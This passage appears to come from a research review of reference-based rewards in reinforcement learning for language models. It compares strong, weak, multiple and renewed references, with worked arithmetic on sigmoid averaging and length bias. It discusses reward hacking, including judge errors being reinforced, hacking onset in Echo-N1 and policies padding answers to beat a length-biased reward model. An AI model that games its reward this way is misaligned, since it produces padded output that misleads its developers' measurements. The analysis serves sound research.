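Training against the best available references left the model worse than no reinforcement learning. Lei and colleagues explain that wins were too rare early on, which made training unstable. When wins are rare, the judge's mistakes also make up a larger share of them. Suppose the judge picks the wrong side in 5% of comparisons. If the outputs deserve to win half the time, 5% of the rewarded wins are mistakes. If they deserve to win 2% of the time, 72% are mistakes, and training mostly reinforces whatever misleads the judge.

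The evidence against weak references is much less convincing. Lei and colleagues say that using the starting policy's own responses as references made the reward saturate quickly and halted progress. But the final score was only 0.18 points below the best result, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.23 across repeated evaluations of the best model. Qwen-Plus may also not have been a much stronger source of references. It averages 83.27 on the three writing benchmarks, compared with 82.17 for the starting policy, and its score of 77.62 on WritingBench itself is lower than the starting policy's.

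Two features of the set-up made the strong references especially hard to beat. Lei and colleagues selected prompts on which the best reference was far better than the policy's response, by an average of 9.2 points compared with 3.6 without selection. They also always showed the output second, which put it at a disadvantage. The best references might therefore do less harm on ordinary prompts if the judge scored each pair in both orders.

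Xu, Zuo and colleagues report that training went better with the worst of five sampled responses as the reference than with a single sample, although their main experiment used the best of several. If scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of five scores 1.16 standard deviations below the mean on average, and its score varies only about two-thirds as much as that of a single sample. Either the lower score or the smaller variation could explain the improvement.

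*Echo-N1* compares training with and without a reference. When the reward was the raw score from a reward model called WorldPM, reward hacking began after about 3,000 samples. When the reward was the predicted probability of beating a fixed reference, hacking began after about 4,000. The second reward has a ceiling as well as a reference, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them caused the short delay.

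#### Errors and padding in the reference

None of these experiments tests references with deliberately added errors or padding, but we can work out part of what would happen. When the reward model scores the response and the reference separately, an error in the reference affects the reward only through the reference's score. If the error doesn't lower that score, the reward is the same as it would be with a correct reference that had the same score. If it does, the reward saturates earlier.

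A judge that reads both texts is more vulnerable to mistakes in the reference. If it can't identify the right answer and treats the reference as reliable, it may mark down an output for contradicting a mistake. Xu, Zuo and colleagues call their reference the "ground truth", but they only ask the judge whether one response is better than the other. This wording is probably safer than telling the judge that the reference is correct.

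Padding in the reference can lower an output's score if the reward model favors length. Suppose the model adds 1 point for every 200 words, regardless of quality, and the reference is 400 words longer than a typical response of equal quality. The typical response then has a win probability of 0.12 against the reference.

| Padding added to the output | Win probability against the typical reference | Win probability against the padded reference |
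| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 400 words | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 800 words | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The first 400 words of padding raise a response's win probability by 0.38 against both the typical reference and the padded one. The next 400 raise it by only 0.10 against the typical reference, but by another 0.38 against the padded one. Padding therefore keeps helping up to a greater length when the reference is long. Removing unusually long references, or choosing references from samples of similar length, would be an easy precaution.

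### One reference or several

Shen and colleagues compared one, three and five references per prompt. The table's first three rows show the win rate minus the loss rate against plain PPO. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and annotators decided the ones it called ties. The last three rows show win rates against plain PPO under the UltraRM reward model.

| Measure | 1 reference | 3 references | 5 references |
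| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness, net wins | 15.7 | 11.7 | 17.7 |
| Helpfulness, net wins | 2.9 | 14.7 | 18.5 |
| Summaries, net wins | 3.0 | 15.0 | 28.0 |
| Anthropic's conversations, UltraRM (%) | 49.2 | 52.4 | 54.4 |
| Summaries, UltraRM (%) | 74.0 | 81.0 | 80.0 |
| PKU safety, UltraRM (%) | 51.4 | 51.4 | 51.8 |

More references helped on helpfulness and summaries, but made little difference on harmlessness or PKU safety. The figures for summaries are doubtful because the printed results show more losses than wins with one reference (45% against 42%) and with three (49% against 34%), although the paper lists both as gains. The wins and losses are probably swapped, since UltraRM also favoured the models trained with contrastive rewards. The largest UltraRM gain on Anthropic's conversations, from 49.2% to 54.4%, is about 1.6 standard errors on 500 prompts, so it could be due to chance.

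Fu and colleagues found no such gain, since one reference did about as well as ten.

The two results are easier to reconcile if we look at when each method averages. Suppose an output scores 7 and two references score 7 and 1, so its centred rewards are 0 and 6. Shen and colleagues average the reference scores, which gives a centred reward of 3. Passing this through a sigmoid would give 0.95. Fu and colleagues first apply the sigmoid to each centred reward, which gives 0.50 and 0.998, and then average to get 0.75.

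Averaging after the sigmoid gives 0.75, the probability of beating a reference picked at random from the two. Averaging the scores first gives 0.95, the probability of beating an imaginary response with their average score. The order also affects how much the policy can still learn. Near a score of 7, a small improvement raises the reward 2.8 times as much when the average comes after the sigmoid, because the output still has the stronger reference to beat. One terrible reference distorts the reward more when the average comes first. If the second reference scored −93 instead of 1, the average reference score would be −43 and the win probability practically 1, whereas averaging after the sigmoid would still give 0.75.

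Applying the sigmoid before averaging helps to explain why Fu and colleagues could manage with one reference. With one reference or ten, the expected reward is the chance of beating a random SFT response. More references only reduce the noise, and an unlucky draw can never change the reward by more than 1. If the averaging came first, the expected reward would also depend on the number of references.

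Shen and colleagues use no sigmoid, so the number of references affects only the noise, which is unbounded. If the output and reference scores each have a standard deviation of 2, the centred reward has a variance of 8 with one reference and 4.8 with five. The critic's input is only the prompt and the output, so it can't predict the extra variation from the references on a new prompt. A gain from several references is therefore more plausible in their set-up than in Fu's.

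There are two ways to combine the references when the reward is a log-sigmoid. Taking the logarithm of the average win probability, 0.75, rewards the output for beating a reference picked at random. Adding the two log-sigmoid rewards instead rewards it for beating both references, if the two judgements are independent. The second method is stricter because one strong reference can keep the reward low.

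### Renewing the reference during training

A policy that improves will eventually outperform a fixed reference. Training then plateaus, and developers who want it to continue need a stronger reference.

Lei and colleagues replace references separately for each prompt. Before training, they collect answers from the starting policy, Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, and a separate judge model grades them. Each prompt starts with its lowest-graded answer as the reference. When the policy beats that answer, the one with the next-higher grade replaces it.

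Training with the schedule gave an average of 84.49 on three writing benchmarks, compared with 83.41 without a schedule. Sorting the data in advance into two stages of difficulty gave 83.83. Standard deviations over repeated evaluations were between 0.23 and 0.54, so the advantage over the two-stage version is uncertain. Some of the gain may also come from avoiding the hardest references early in training rather than from adjusting to the policy as it changes.

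One win is enough to move a prompt to a harder reference, and the schedule never moves it back. If the policy beats a reference only 20% of the time, it has a 67% chance of at least one win in five attempts. Lucky wins and judge errors can therefore leave a prompt with a reference that is too strong, and such references did the most harm in the experiment with fixed references. Requiring several wins, or allowing a prompt to return to an easier reference, would reduce this risk.

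Shen and colleagues suggest using the trained policy to supply the references for a second round of training, but leave this to future work. For their centred reward, new references would change only the noise and the size of the rewards, since subtracting the reference's reward doesn't affect the optimal policy. For a sigmoid or log-sigmoid reward, new references would change the optimal policy.

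Renewed references would also remove the ceiling on the total reward the policy can gain. If the developer renews the reference each time the policy's score rises by 2 points, the reward restarts at 0.50 each round, and another 2 points add another 0.38. If the policy has learned to pad its answers, the new references are padded too, and it can beat them only by padding more or improving in some other way. The KL penalty still limits how far the policy can move.

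Progress is also harder to follow, because the win probability returns to about 0.50 after each renewal even if the policy has improved. A developer would need to keep a fixed set of references for monitoring. *RRC* favours anchors from a reference policy for a related reason, which is that they put all outputs on a shared scale of quality. The references in the schedule used by Lei and colleagues can't pick up habits that the policy learns later, because they are all written before training. But the list is finite, and once the policy beats the last answer on it, the reward saturates as with any fixed reference.
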